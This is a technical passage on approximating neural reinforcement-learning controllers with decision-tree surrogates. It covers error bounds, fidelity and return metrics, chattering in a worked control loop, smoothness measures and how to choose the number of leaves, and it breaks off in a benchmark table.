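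Soft borders blend the outputs of neighbouring regions. A *soft split* sends a state down both branches with weights that change gradually, so the tree's output is a weighted average of its leaves. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees (2025)* uses soft trees to imitate a heating controller. A *fuzzy rule* applies to a degree between 0 and 1. In a *Takagi-Sugeno-Kang* (TSK) system, the action is the average of the rules' outputs fᵢ(s), weighted by the degrees wᵢ(s) to which they apply:

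u(s) = Σ wᵢ(s) · fᵢ(s) / Σ wᵢ(s).

Soft borders can also supply the missing slope if they are wide enough. For example, the rules "if x is low, the action is 0.7" and "if x is high, the action is −0.7" can have weights (1 − x)/2 and (1 + x)/2. Their weighted average is then 0.7 · (1 − x)/2 − 0.7 · (1 + x)/2 = −0.7x, which matches the teacher exactly. Narrow soft borders make the function continuous but hardly change its average error. If each border of the four-leaf tree is softened over a width of 0.05, the action still changes by 0.35 there, a slope ten times as steep as the teacher's, and stays flat everywhere else.

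Linear outputs with soft borders address both defects. The controller in *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) blends the outputs of linear formulas this way, using 16 bell-shaped membership functions. But a neural network first turns the cart-pole state into 127 learned features, and the rules refer to those instead of angles and speeds, so this controller isn't a readable example.

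Friedman's method removes the jumps without blending. It replaces the hard step in each split with a hinge, max(0, x − t), which is zero up to the threshold t and then rises in a straight line, so the pieces meet at the border.

### Staircase borders

Changing the outputs or softening the borders does not change the borders' direction. A split on one variable can only draw a line parallel to an axis, but a controller's natural borders are often diagonal. For example, whether a pole needs a push to the right depends on its angle and rotation speed together. A slight lean to the right is harmless if the pole is already swinging back.

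Suppose a teacher pushes right when x₁ + x₂ > 0 and left otherwise. In the square where both variables run from −1 to 1, the border between the two actions is a diagonal line. A tree can cut the square into m equal vertical strips and then cut each strip horizontally where the diagonal crosses its middle. This takes L = 2m leaves and turns the diagonal into a staircase. In each strip, two small triangles with a combined area of 1/m² end up on the wrong side. Across all strips, these triangles make up 1/(4m) = 1/(2L) of the square. The tree is therefore wrong in 5% of states with 10 leaves, and it needs 50 leaves to get this down to 1%. A single *oblique split*, which tests the sum x₁ + x₂, matches the teacher exactly with two leaves.

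Smooth teachers pose the same difficulty. Friedman explained that a linear function's lines of equal value usually run at an angle to the axes, so a tree needs many boxes to trace them. For the teacher with eight variables, cutting the state space into 16 slices of equal thickness along the sum x₁ + … + x₈ explains about 97% of the variance, while the best 16 boxes a tree can make explain 37.5%. This is an argument for surrogates with oblique conditions, such as the rules that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues extract with ORCAID, even though each condition is harder to read.

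The gain is smaller with a curved teacher, because the best direction for the slices changes from place to place. Davydov, Kozynenko and Skorokhodov (2019), in *Optimal approximation order of piecewise constants on convex partitions*, study how fast the error can fall when constants on N regions approximate a smooth function. The (unsquared) error falls as N^(−1/d) if the regions are about as wide as they are long, but can fall as N^(−2/(d+1)) if they may be any convex shape. The faster rate comes from dividing the space into small cubes and slicing each one across the direction in which the function changes fastest. No partition into convex regions gives a better rate for a function that curves like a bowl at some point.

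With eight variables, halving the error takes 256 times as many regions at the slower rate and about 23 times as many at the faster rate. Oblique splits therefore help a great deal, but constant outputs still require many regions.

### Averaging within leaves

The bound of 1 − L^(−2/d) applies to every division into boxes, including the best one, so replacing CART's greedy search with a perfect search would not exceed it.

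Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, found the same problem with a broader class of targets. An *additive* function is a sum of separate functions of each variable, φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …, each of which may be curved. Linear functions are a special case. Tan and colleagues proved that when a tree is fitted to n noisy samples of an additive function in which s of the variables matter, the expected squared error cannot fall faster than n^(−2/(s+2)), even if someone who knows the true function chooses the boxes. For technical reasons, the proof assumes that one sample determines the boxes and a separate one determines the leaf averages.

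The rate follows from a trade-off. The error of a tree with L leaves is at least the average variance of the target within its leaves plus Lσ²/(2n), where σ² is the noise variance. The first term shrinks no faster than L^(−2/s), by much the same box argument as above. (A lemma in their proof puts the variance of a box at 1/6 of its weighted squared sides instead of 1/12, but this mistake affects only the constants, not the rate.) The second term grows with L because more leaves mean fewer samples in each average. The two balance when L grows as n^(s/(s+2)), and the error is then of order n^(−2/(s+2)).

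With ten relevant variables, halving the squared error takes 64 times as much data. Methods designed for additive functions need only about 2.8 times as much. In simulations with 50 variables, 10 or 20 of which mattered, CART's error fell very slowly, though nearly as fast as the bound allows.

Tan and colleagues attribute the poor copying to what they call *leaf-only averaging*, meaning that a tree computes each leaf's action only from the states in that leaf. A teacher such as u = −0.7x has the same slope everywhere, so data from one part of the range could help predict actions in the rest, but the tree cannot use it that way. Random forests, which average many different trees, improved markedly faster in the same simulations, but nobody can read a forest as an explanation.

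When a surrogate copies a deterministic teacher, the labels have no noise, so σ² in the theorem is zero and the second part of the error disappears. The remaining error is the variance within the leaves, which only more leaves can reduce. For a tree that has to stay small enough to read, this is arguably worse than the theorem's original result, because collecting more data will not help.

Greedy search can also contribute to the error. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves further lower bounds for greedily grown trees. The earlier teacher that pushes right when position and velocity have the same sign shows why such bounds are possible. Four boxes describe it exactly, but no first split improves the fit enough to lead a greedy search to them. For smooth, roughly additive controllers, though, a better search is unlikely to help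 much.

### Controllers that suit a tree better

The calculation for eight variables assumed equal gains, independent variables and a smooth linear response. Real controllers can violate all three assumptions, often in ways that make them easier for a tree to copy.

Unequal gains reduce the number of leaves needed the most. Suppose each of the eight gains is half the one before. The first variable accounts for 75% of the variance of the action, and the first three account for more than 98%. A tree that cuts the first variable into eight parts, the second into four and the third into two has 64 leaves and explains 94.9% of the variance. With equal gains, reaching 95% would take at least 160,000 leaves. Friedman adds that different variables can matter in different regions, and that a tree can exploit this because it chooses each split separately.

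This objection is largely right, and d in the bound is best read as the number of variables that matter substantially. But a variable that matters little on average can be decisive in rare situations. For example, the cart's position may hardly affect the push until the cart nears the end of the track. A tree that ignores position can explain nearly all of the variance but leave out the behaviour a safety reviewer most needs to see.

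The states may also fill fewer dimensions than there are variables. If all eight variables always rose and fell together, the action would depend on x₁ alone, and five leaves would explain over 95%. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, give a reason to expect something like this. They proved that the states a learned controller reaches from a given state within a short time lie close to a curved surface of at most 2a + 1 dimensions, where a is the number of actions. The proof assumes deterministic physics and extremely wide networks with two layers. In four simulated robot tasks, the dimension they estimated from trained controllers' runs was below this limit and far below the number of state variables.

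On a smooth surface of m dimensions, m of the variables usually determine the others, at least locally, so the bound's exponent becomes roughly −2/m. For cart-pole, with one action, m is at most 3, and reaching 95% takes about 90 leaves instead of 400. For half-cheetah, with six actions, the theorem only reduces 17 dimensions to 13, and a teacher with equal gains still requires hundreds of millions of leaves. The low measured dimensions therefore give more reason to expect small trees than the theorem does. The number of actions may also help explain why the trees of Ringer and Tokic fell short on half-cheetah and the walking robot, which have six actions each, but not on the swimmer, which has two, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

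The thin surface describes only the states visited in the teacher's own runs. When the tree controls the system, its errors push the system off that surface. DAgger and added noise both deliberately collect states from outside it, so the training data also vary in the dimensions the surface lacks.

Finally, the teacher may not be smooth. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde et al., 2021) investigates why trained controllers often switch between the extremes of their range, which engineers call *bang-bang control*. Optimal control theory predicts this for some rewards. Suppose the force acts linearly on the motion and lies between −1 and 1. At each moment the best action a maximises λa − c(a), where λ measures how much a push improves future reward and c(a) is the penalty for the push.

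- If pushing is free, λa is a straight line, so its maximum lies at −1 or 1.
- If the cost is |a|, the best action is −1, 0 or 1.
- If the cost is a², the best action is λ/2, up to the limits of the range, and it varies smoothly.

Many standard benchmarks do not penalize effort. Seyde and colleagues replaced the usual continuous output with a choice between the two extremes, and the restricted controllers did about as well on most tasks across four learning algorithms. They also trained restricted controllers to imitate ordinary ones, which worked well on every task they tried except the humanoid. On a cart-pole task that penalized effort, the ordinary controller used extreme forces to swing the pole up and then nearly zero force to balance it.

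A tree may therefore do well on a benchmark because the teacher hardly used its continuous range. It would not do as well on a machine whose designers penalise effort to save energy and wear. A histogram of the teacher's actions quickly shows whether they are spread across the range or concentrated at a few values.

Constant leaves suit a switching teacher if its borders run parallel to the axes. Chatterjee and Goswami (2019) showed in *Adaptive Estimation of Multivariate Piecewise Polynomials and Bounded Variation Functions* that when the target is constant on k reasonably regular boxes, an optimal tree fitted to N noisy grid points has an average squared error of order k · log N/N. This error is nearly as low as it would be if the boxes were known in advance.

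A tree can only approximate a diagonal border with boxes. In d dimensions the border has d − 1 dimensions, so covering it takes about h^(−(d−1)) boxes of side h and leaves a layer of thickness h partly wrong. With L leaves, the share of wrong states therefore falls only as L^(−1/(d−1)). If a switch depends equally on eight variables, halving that share takes about 128 times as many leaves. For the smooth teacher, the bound requires only 16 times as many to halve the squared error. Switching therefore makes a teacher easier to copy mainly when few variables decide the switch. Mountain car has only two state variables, and there Ringer and Tokic's trees never grew beyond 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048. A tree without other limits stops growing only when there is nothing left to separate within its leaves, so the teacher probably gives the same action across large regions.

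## Testing the tree: agreement, reward and smoothness

A finished tree needs two kinds of test, because it can do well on one and badly on the other. The first gives the tree and the teacher network the same recorded states and compares their actions. The second lets the tree control the machine, so that its errors affect which states it encounters next.

### Comparing actions in the same states

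The *mean squared error* (MSE) averages the squared difference between the tree's action π̂(s) and the teacher's action π\*(s) over n states that played no part in the fitting:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (π̂(sᵢ) − π\*(sᵢ))².

Its size means little without knowing how much the teacher's actions vary, so people often convert it into explained variance:

R² = 1 − MSE / (variance of the teacher's actions).

A perfect copy scores 1, and a tree that always outputs the teacher's average action scores 0. A negative score means that the tree does worse than that constant output.

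Neither number depends on how the errors are arranged, yet the arrangement can matter more than the size. Consider a machine with one state variable that moves from x to x′ = 1.2x + u in each step. Without a push, x grows by 20% per step. The teacher u = −0.7x from the earlier examples turns this into x′ = 0.5x, so the state halves every step and settles at 0. Here are some surrogates with the same MSE of 0.01:

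- If the surrogate always pushes 0.1 too far to the right, then x′ = 0.5x + 0.1, and the state settles at 0.2.
- If it always pushes 0.1 too hard towards 0, it overshoots, and the state ends up jumping between 0.067 and −0.067.
- If it is exact in 99% of states and off by 1 in the rest, it works perfectly until the state enters that 1%. A single push can then throw the state across half its range.

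A third measure is the share of states in which the tree's action lies within some tolerance of the teacher's. It is easier to explain to an engineer than a squared error, but the result depends heavily on the tolerance. In the four-leaf copy of u = −0.7x, the error is spread evenly between −0.175 and 0.175, so the tree counts as correct in 29% of states with a tolerance of 0.05, in 57% with 0.1, and in all of them with 0.175. Evaluators should choose the tolerance before they see the results and base it on the machine, for example on the smallest change in force that the motor can produce.

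### Comparing whole runs

Once each controller runs the machine by itself, the two soon visit different states. One can still compare the runs step by step, but a walking robot with the right gait would then score badly for being a tenth of a second late. *Dynamic time warping* allows either run to wait while the other moves on, and finds the pairing with the smallest total difference. If d(i, j) is the difference between value i of one run and value j of the other, the algorithm fills in a table using

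D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min(D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)),

and the last entry is the distance between the runs. Suppose the teacher pushes with 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 and the tree with 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0. Step by step, the pushes differ by 4 in total, but the warped distance is 0. This is reasonable for a gait, where the starting moment is arbitrary. For balancing it is too lenient, since a push that comes one step late may come too late. Limiting how far the pairing can shift reduces the problem.

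The *return ratio* is the total reward the surrogate earns divided by the teacher's. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues average it over runs and report it next to the MSE on test data. The ratio depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If a teacher earns 100 points in 100 steps and a tree earns 50 in the same number of steps, the ratio is 50%. Adding one point to every step's reward raises the ratio to 150/200, or 75%, although both controllers behave exactly as before. When returns are negative, a ratio above 1 means that the surrogate did worse than the teacher. Reporting the returns themselves is safer, together with the return of a random controller for scale.

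Even a sensible ratio says little about whether the surrogate acts like the teacher. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, fitted several kinds of surrogate to networks that land a simulated spacecraft. The lander has eight state variables and four commands: fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing. Agreement here is simply the share of states in which surrogate and teacher choose the same command. These are the results for a teacher trained with DQN, a standard method for discrete actions:

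| Surrogate | Agreement with teacher | Return, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree agrees with the network more often than the logistic regression does, but it earns far less reward. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That is right for a surrogate that will replace the network. But the logistic regression is suspect as an explanation because it earns almost twice the network's return, so it must be doing something important that the network does not do. For an explanation, a return far above the network's is as much of a warning as one far below it.

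The paper does not break down the disagreements, but two causes seem likely. The surrogates learned only from the teacher's own runs, without the recovery states that DAgger adds. Agreement also counts every state equally, although a wrong command just above the ground does more harm than one high up. A lack of leaves is a less likely cause, because the scores are for the full, unpruned trees rather than the three-level trees printed in the paper.

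The ranking also changed with the teacher. Logistic regression kept more of the return with a PPO teacher (99.1%, against 81.8% for the tree), but the tree kept more with a teacher trained with A2C (55.0%, against 44.9% for logistic regression). The DQN result therefore shows that the two measures can disagree, but it is no reason to prefer logistic regression in general.

In two Atari games, the same paper's A2C teachers repeated one action throughout, so every surrogate matched them trivially. One should therefore always compare agreement with the share of the teacher's most common action. If a network does nothing in 90% of states, a tree that always does nothing reaches 90% agreement. Explained variance already corrects for this, since a constant guess scores 0.

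### A loop worked by hand

The machine x′ = 1.2x + u shows how a tree can score well on recorded states and still control badly. The four-leaf copy of u = −0.7x has thresholds at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and pushes with 0.525, 0.175, −0.175 and −0.525. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, it explains 93.75% of the variance of the teacher's actions. Both controllers now start at x = 0.4:

| Step | Teacher: state | Teacher: push | Tree: state | Tree: push |
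|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | −0.280 | 0.400 | −0.175 |
| 1 | 0.200 | −0.140 | 0.305 | −0.175 |
| 2 | 0.100 | −0.070 | 0.191 | −0.175 |
| 3 | 0.050 | −0.035 | 0.054 | −0.175 |
| 4 | 0.025 | −0.018 | −0.110 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.013 | −0.009 | 0.043 | −0.175 |
| 6 | 0.006 | −0.004 | −0.123 | 0.175 |
| 7 | 0.003 | −0.002 | 0.027 | −0.175 |
| 8 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.143 | 0.175 |

The tree does a decent job for three steps. At step 3 the state is 0.054, where the teacher would push with −0.038, but the tree has no push weaker than −0.175, so it overshoots. From then on it keeps switching rapidly between its two middle pushes, which engineers call *chattering*.

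The state never settles under the tree's control because the tree has no resting point. To stay in place, the state must satisfy x = 1.2x + u, which requires u = −0.2x. A push of −0.175 would hold the state only at 0.875, but the tree applies −0.525 there. A push of −0.525 would hold it only at 2.625, which is outside the range. The same holds for negative states, with the signs reversed. The state also never approaches a repeating pattern, because two nearby states in the same leaf receive the same push, so the gap between them grows by 20% per step until a border separates them.

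The swings stay small because the state cannot leave the range from −0.175 to 0.175 once it is inside. The largest overshoot starts next to 0 and ends at ±0.175. For an even number of leaves L of equal width, the same argument gives a limit of 0.7/L, so doubling the number of leaves halves this limit but does not stop the swings.

The earlier tests give very different results for this tree. If the reward is one point for each step with x between −1 and 1, the tree earns as much as the teacher. If the reward is −x² per step, the teacher loses about 0.21 points over 1,000 steps and the tree about 12.7. The ratio of the tree's return to the teacher's is then about 60, but because both returns are negative, a higher ratio means a worse tree. Explained variance (R²) depends heavily on which states are used to measure it. In the states that the tree visits in a long run, its MSE is about 0.016,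 only one and a half times the 0.010 measured over the whole range. But those states are near 0, where the teacher's pushes hardly vary, so R² drops from 0.94 to about −1.6. Every reported R² should therefore state which controller produced the states, and it is worth computing R² on both the teacher's states and the tree's.

A tree with an odd number of leaves behaves differently because its middle leaf applies no push. With five equal leaves, the thresholds lie at ±0.2 and ±0.6, the pushes are ±0.56, ±0.28 and 0, and the tree explains 96% of the variance. Starting at 0.3, the state first drops to 0.08. It then drifts outwards through 0.096, 0.115, 0.138, 0.166 and 0.199 to 0.239, where the next leaf pushes it back to 0.007. After 19 more steps, it reaches the threshold again and is pushed back once more.

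| | Four leaves | Five leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, x spread evenly | 93.75% | 96% |
| Farthest the state strays in the long run | 0.175 | 0.24 |
| Average change in push from one step to the next | about 0.22 | below 0.06 |
| Behaviour near the target | constant switching | slow drift, then a kick |

The five-leaf tree is gentler on the motor but lets the state stray further. Which tree is better depends on the machine and can't be judged from the two-point difference in explained variance. Whether a resting leaf is enough to settle the state also depends on the machine. If the state shrank on its own, as in x′ = 0.9x + u, the five-leaf tree would let it settle at 0, while the four-leaf tree would still chatter.

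### Measuring smoothness

The simplest measure of chattering is the average change in action between consecutive steps,

(1/N) · Σ |u(k) − u(k−1)|.

In the long run, the four-leaf tree reverses its push in about 62% of steps. Each reversal changes the push by 0.35, so the average change per step is the 0.22 shown in the table. The teacher's average change tends to 0.

This average can miss a tremor that rides on a larger movement. Suppose the push rises by 0.04 per step, and a tremor adds 0.01 and subtracts 0.01 in turn. The changes alternate between 0.02 and 0.06, and their average is 0.04, exactly as it would be without the tremor. Measures based on frequency avoid this. A Fourier transform splits the sequence of actions into sine waves, and Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, turn the result into a score,

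Sm = 2/(n · f_s) · Σ Mᵢ · fᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the amplitude of the wave with frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequencies, and f_s is the number of actions per second. Lower scores mean smoother control. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) uses both kinds of measure on aircraft controllers and notes that the frequency score picks up small high-frequency differences that the average change does not show. Mysore and colleagues warn that scores from different control problems are not necessarily comparable.

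The score multiplies amplitude by frequency, so a slow swing of size 1 at 1 hertz gets the same score as a tremor of size 0.1 at 10 hertz. A motor may tolerate the first and overheat from the second. *Athena-WBC* (2026) separates the two by reporting the share of variation in a humanoid robot's actions that lies at high frequencies. The share was 6.3% for a controller trained without smoothing and 0.9% for a smoother baseline. But this share doesn't measure the size of the variation, so a negligible tremor around a constant push would score close to 100%. Reporting both the average change and the high-frequency share covers most cases.

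A tree meant to explain a network should match the network's own smoothness score, because some networks are jerky themselves. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) measures *jerk*, how abruptly a planned motion changes, from third differences of the robot hand's position, and divides the copy's jerk by the original's. A ratio of 1 is ideal. A ratio below 1 means the copy is too smooth, which is also an error if the copy is supposed to show how the original behaves.

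These measures all require running the controller. Another test needs only individual states: it adds a little noise to each one and measures how much the action changes. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call low sensitivity to such changes *spatial smoothness*, as opposed to *temporal smoothness*, which concerns consecutive states in a run. In a tree with constant leaves, a little noise has no effect inside a leaf but can change the action sharply at a border. Moving x across a border, from 0.495 to 0.505, changes the teacher's push by 0.007 and the four-leaf tree's by 0.35, fifty times as much. Since most states lie away from a border, the average sensitivity may look harmless, so one should also check the largest changes.

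### Chattering on a simulated pole

The pole-balancing tree of Al-Tamari and Kadour behaves much like the four-leaf loop. Their teacher, trained with a continuous-action method called TD3, held the pole nearly still. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes, but its chattering pushes made the pole swing back and forth between an angle on the left and one on the right, a self-sustaining oscillation called a *limit cycle*. A histogram of the pole's angle shows this as two peaks, one on each side of upright. The oscillation does not affect the return, because the reward depends only on the pole staying up.

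Al-Tamari and Kadour gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its rotation speed, so that one split could draw a diagonal border between "push left" and "push right", but the tree still chattered. This fits the worked loop, which has only one state variable and so no diagonal borders, and chatters because its smallest push is too strong.

Some of the paper's details are less reliable. It lists MSE and R² among its measures but gives no values, so we cannot tell how close a copy the chattering tree was. It also reports a swing of about ±0.5 radians (29 degrees) and says this is within the failure limit of ±0.209 radians (12 degrees). That is impossible, because a pole at 0.5 radians would have ended the episode, and every episode ran to the end. The true swing must have been below 0.209 radians, and the 0.5 is probably a slip in the decimal point or the units. The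 two peaks and the chattering do not depend on that figure. Finally, the paper treats the bounded swing as mathematical proof of stability, but fifty successful simulations are only good evidence for the starting positions they covered. The limit of 0.175 in the worked loop is proven, because it follows from the equations for every state in the range.

### When lost smoothness matters

If the network stays in control, the tree's chattering never reaches a motor, but a reader of the tree may conclude that the network switches between a few fixed forces when it actually adjusts the force gradually. Labelling each leaf with the range of actions the network takes there would largely prevent this.

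If the tree takes over, the cost depends on the hardware. The best evidence comes from comparisons between networks, but a motor responds to its commands in the same way wherever they come from. Mysore and colleagues flew a small drone with an existing network controller whose commands oscillated rapidly, and with networks that they had trained to avoid abrupt changes. The average current fell from 22.87 to 4.86 amperes. The smoother controllers were less accurate, with the average error in rotation speed rising from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second. (A conventional hand-tuned controller drew 8.07 amperes with an error of 5.01, so smoothness did not have to cost accuracy on this drone.)

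Passengers also notice abrupt control. In *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control*, Liang, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested automatic emergency braking in a driving simulator. Every controller stopped for the pedestrian every time, so their success rates were the same. But the typical jerk during braking was about half as large with their smooth controller as with the method it was built on (47.9 against 97.5).

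A controller that succeeds in simulation can also fail on real hardware. Ahn and colleagues trained a robot arm to move its hand to a target and stay within 10 centimetres of it for a second. In simulation, ordinary PPO controllers and smoothed ones both succeeded every time. On the real arm, the ordinary controllers oscillated more strongly than in simulation and succeeded on 8.3% of targets, against 72.2% for the smoothed ones. The gap was much smaller when the task was to put a cube on a table. The ordinary controllers succeeded 40% of the time and the smoothed ones 50%, a difference of one trial out of ten. The arm only had to approach the target and let go, so holding still mattered less. Chattering is probably most harmful in tasks that end with holding a position, such as balancing a pole.

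The tree also has a smaller *stability margin* than its teacher, meaning that its loop can absorb less delay or modelling error. Suppose each push in the worked loop is based on the state one step earlier, as with a slow sensor. The teacher still brings the state to 0, although it overshoots on the way. The four-leaf tree responds to each crossing one step late, and its swings can reach 0.385 instead of 0.175. A test without delay would not show this, so the test runs should include the delays and noise expected on the real machine.

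Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest passing the tree's output through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes. That has risks of its own, because a filter also delays the response. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to an already trained network in a simple tracking task, two caused some overshoot and oscillation, and a third led to complete loss of control. The worked loop shows why. Let the machine receive a running average,

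v(k) = α · u(k) + (1 − α) · v(k−1),

where α is the weight of the newest push. With heavy filtering, the teacher's loop oscillates, and the size of the oscillation changes by a factor of √(1.2 · (1 − α)) per step. If α is below 1/6, this factor exceeds 1, so even the perfect teacher loses control. Lighter filtering with α = ½ halves the tree's largest jump. The tree still has no resting point, so the state keeps moving. Anyone who adds a filter should therefore repeat all the closed-loop tests with the filter in place.

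Smoother is not always better either. Liang and colleagues also compared controllers that split the power demand of an electric vehicle between a fuel cell and a battery:

| Controller | Fluctuation of actions | Operating cost (yuan) | Final battery charge (target 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 0.205 | 182 | 0.22 |
| SmODE | 0.105 | 213 | 0.17 |
| L2C2 | 0.107 | 187 | 0.26 |
| Their method | 0.127 | 157 | 0.40 |

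SmODE and L2C2, two earlier smoothing methods, produced the smoothest actions but cost more to run than the ordinary controller. A surrogate's smoothness score therefore doesn't show how well it performs the task.

The main evidence that abrupt control can be harmless comes from Seyde and colleagues, whose controllers used only the two extreme forces and still matched ordinary ones on most benchmarks. When they tested both kinds with slower control, delayed or missing sensor readings, and sensor noise, the two lost similar amounts of reward. Their explanation is that a robot's own mass acts as a low-pass filter. Fast switching therefore hardly shows in the motion of a heavy machine. If the force on a 1-kilogram cart switches between 3 and −3 newtons every 0.02 seconds, the cart moves back and forth by F · t²/(4m) = 3 · 0.0004/4 metres, or 0.3 millimetres. If the force switches every second,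 the cart moves by 75 centimetres.

This argument covers the machine's motion, not the wear on its motors and gears. Seyde and colleagues warn that such control can damage real systems. When the reward included a penalty for effort, their two-force controller could still swing up a pole and balance it, but it continually incurred the penalty because it could not push gently. A tree without a leaf near zero force has the same problem.

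### Coarse actions and coarse regions

An October 2026 study by Yi and colleagues appears to strengthen the case for constant leaves. It compares continuous robot controllers, which output real numbers, with discrete ones, which choose each coordinate of the motion from 512 fixed levels. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the best discrete controllers succeeded in 53.9% of attempts and their continuous counterparts in 52.7%. Both refine each action over several rounds. Among controllers that compute the action in one pass, the discrete version succeeded in 49.2% of attempts and the continuous one in 38.8%, but the discrete version needed a technique that sharpens its predictions and succeeded in only 27.1% without it. The accuracy of the predicted actions showed no consistent relation to success, which is further evidence against judging a surrogate by its MSE alone.

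These results support only the use of coarse *actions*. The controllers still take detailed camera images and joint positions as input, and a large network determines where the action switches from one level to the next. The two-force controllers of Seyde and colleagues were also networks, and could place the border between the forces anywhere in the state space. A small tree has coarse actions and must also divide the whole state space into a few boxes.

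Coarse regions usually lose far more of the variance than coarse actions do. For the earlier teacher with eight variables, rounding the action to 16 levels keeps about 97% of the variance, while the best tree with 16 leaves keeps 37.5%. Neither study tested anything like the boxes, so neither supports the claim that a small tree will control as well as its teacher.

Running the teacher with each action rounded to the nearest value in the tree's leaves separates the two effects for any tree. If the rounded teacher controls well and the tree does not, the available actions are fine enough and the problem is the regions, so more leaves or oblique splits may help. If the rounded teacher also chatters, better borders alone will not stop the chattering. In the worked loop, rounding the teacher to ±0.175 and ±0.525 reproduces the four-leaf tree exactly, so the chattering there comes entirely from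 the missing small pushes. The tree can supply them only with more leaves or with leaves that output something other than a constant.

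## Choosing the number of leaves

With more leaves, a tree can divide the input space into smaller regions and vary its output in smaller steps, but a person has more to read. It is necessary to fit and compare trees of many sizes to find out whether half as many leaves would work as well, or whether twice as many would fix a serious fault.

### The procedure

1. Fix the largest number of leaves the reader can use, before fitting anything.
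2. Fit trees with at most 2, 4, 8, 16 leaves and so on, to well beyond that limit. Repeat each size with several fresh data sets.
3. Measure each tree's fidelity, return and smoothness. Measure the teacher's return and smoothness too.
4. Plot the three measures against the number of leaves, including the spread between repeats.
5. Choose a tree within the limit, test it once more on new runs, and report the whole curve along with it.

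The leaf limit comes first because anyone who has already seen the scores will be tempted to call the best-scoring size readable. If every tree within the limit copies the teacher badly, that result should be reported, and a different kind of surrogate may work better. The last test checks whether the chosen tree scored well by luck, since the best score among many trees is usually a little too high. A tree meant to explain the controller should have the highest fidelity, while one meant to replace it needs a good return and acceptable smoothness.

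Doubling the number of leaves at each step is a suitable way to compare tree sizes because, for a linear teacher with d equally important variables, each doubling multiplies the unexplained variance by the same factor, at best 2^(−2/d). At that best rate, halving the unexplained variance takes one doubling with two variables and four with eight. A few small trees therefore give a rough forecast of how well a larger one would do.

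The three measures can level off at very different sizes. In the loop x′ = 1.2x + u with the teacher u = −0.7x, suppose the reward is one point for each step that x stays between −1 and 1:

| Leaves | Variance explained | Return, as a share of the teacher's | Average change in push per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 100% | 0.22 |
| 8 | 98.4% | 100% | 0.11 |
| 16 | 99.6% | 100% | 0.05 |

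Two leaves are enough if return is the only criterion, and explained variance improves little after eight. Each doubling of the leaf count halves the strength of the chattering but does not make it less frequent. Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree also had a perfect return but switched constantly. The leaf-count studies described below all measure return or agreement, but none measures how smoothness changes with the number of leaves, so that measurement is still missing for realistic controllers.

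### Leaves and depth

Many studies limit a tree's depth, the number of tests on its longest path, instead of its number of leaves. Depth limits how long the explanation of a single action can be, while the leaf count measures how much there is to read in total. A depth of 7, the limit Al-Tamari and Kadour chose, allows up to 128 leaves, and a depth of 20 allows more than a million.

A tree can also have few leaves but long paths. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to reconnect lines in a simulated power grid, choosing among 219 discrete actions. They capped its surrogate tree at 100 leaves, and it grew 18 levels deep, although a balanced tree of that size needs only 7. The average path still has fewer than five tests, because one leaf in the top three levels covers 89.6% of the samples. A depth limit of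 7 would have cut off the long paths for rare situations, which may be the ones an engineer most needs to check.

The same tree shows how little one leaf count and one score reveal. It chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. If the large leaf covers the same share of those states, always choosing that leaf's action would match the network in at least 68% of them, so the other 99 leaves add at most about ten percentage points. The tree also earned 23% more reward than the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and still chose its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always chooses the same action in a given state. The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree mainly on how the grid was connected. The tree is therefore a doubtful explanation of the network, though it may be a better controller.

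For a fixed total size, letting branches differ in length usually helps. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* compares full trees with lopsided ones at 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. Given enough tests, the lopsided trees came closer to the teacher's reward over two weeks of held-out data. This is probably partly because they were grown one step at a time, which was more stable than training all the splits of a soft tree at once. If the tree is meant for a human reader, it makes sense to limit the number of leaves and also report the depth and average path length.

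### The nine-task benchmark

The broadest evidence on plain CART trees with continuous actions comes from a benchmark that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues published in July 2026. For each of nine simulated tasks, they trained three networks with DDPG, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, and fitted three surrogates to each network, so every result is an average over nine runs. Each surrogate controlled its machine for 1,000 episodes. They increased the trees' maximum depth until the error on test data stopped falling, and ran a DAgger loop at each depth.

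Their tables give a size score instead of a leaf count. The score charges every leaf for each input variable and for each test on its path. A mountain car tree with two inputs, eight leaves and three tests per path scores 8 · (2 + 3) = 40. Working backwards gives the approximate leaf counts below, as ranges where the path lengths are uncertain. These are the trees that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues selected as best:

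| Task | States sampled | Depth limit | Leaves | Return ratio | Test error / training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1,000 | 5 | 26 | 99% | 2.9 |
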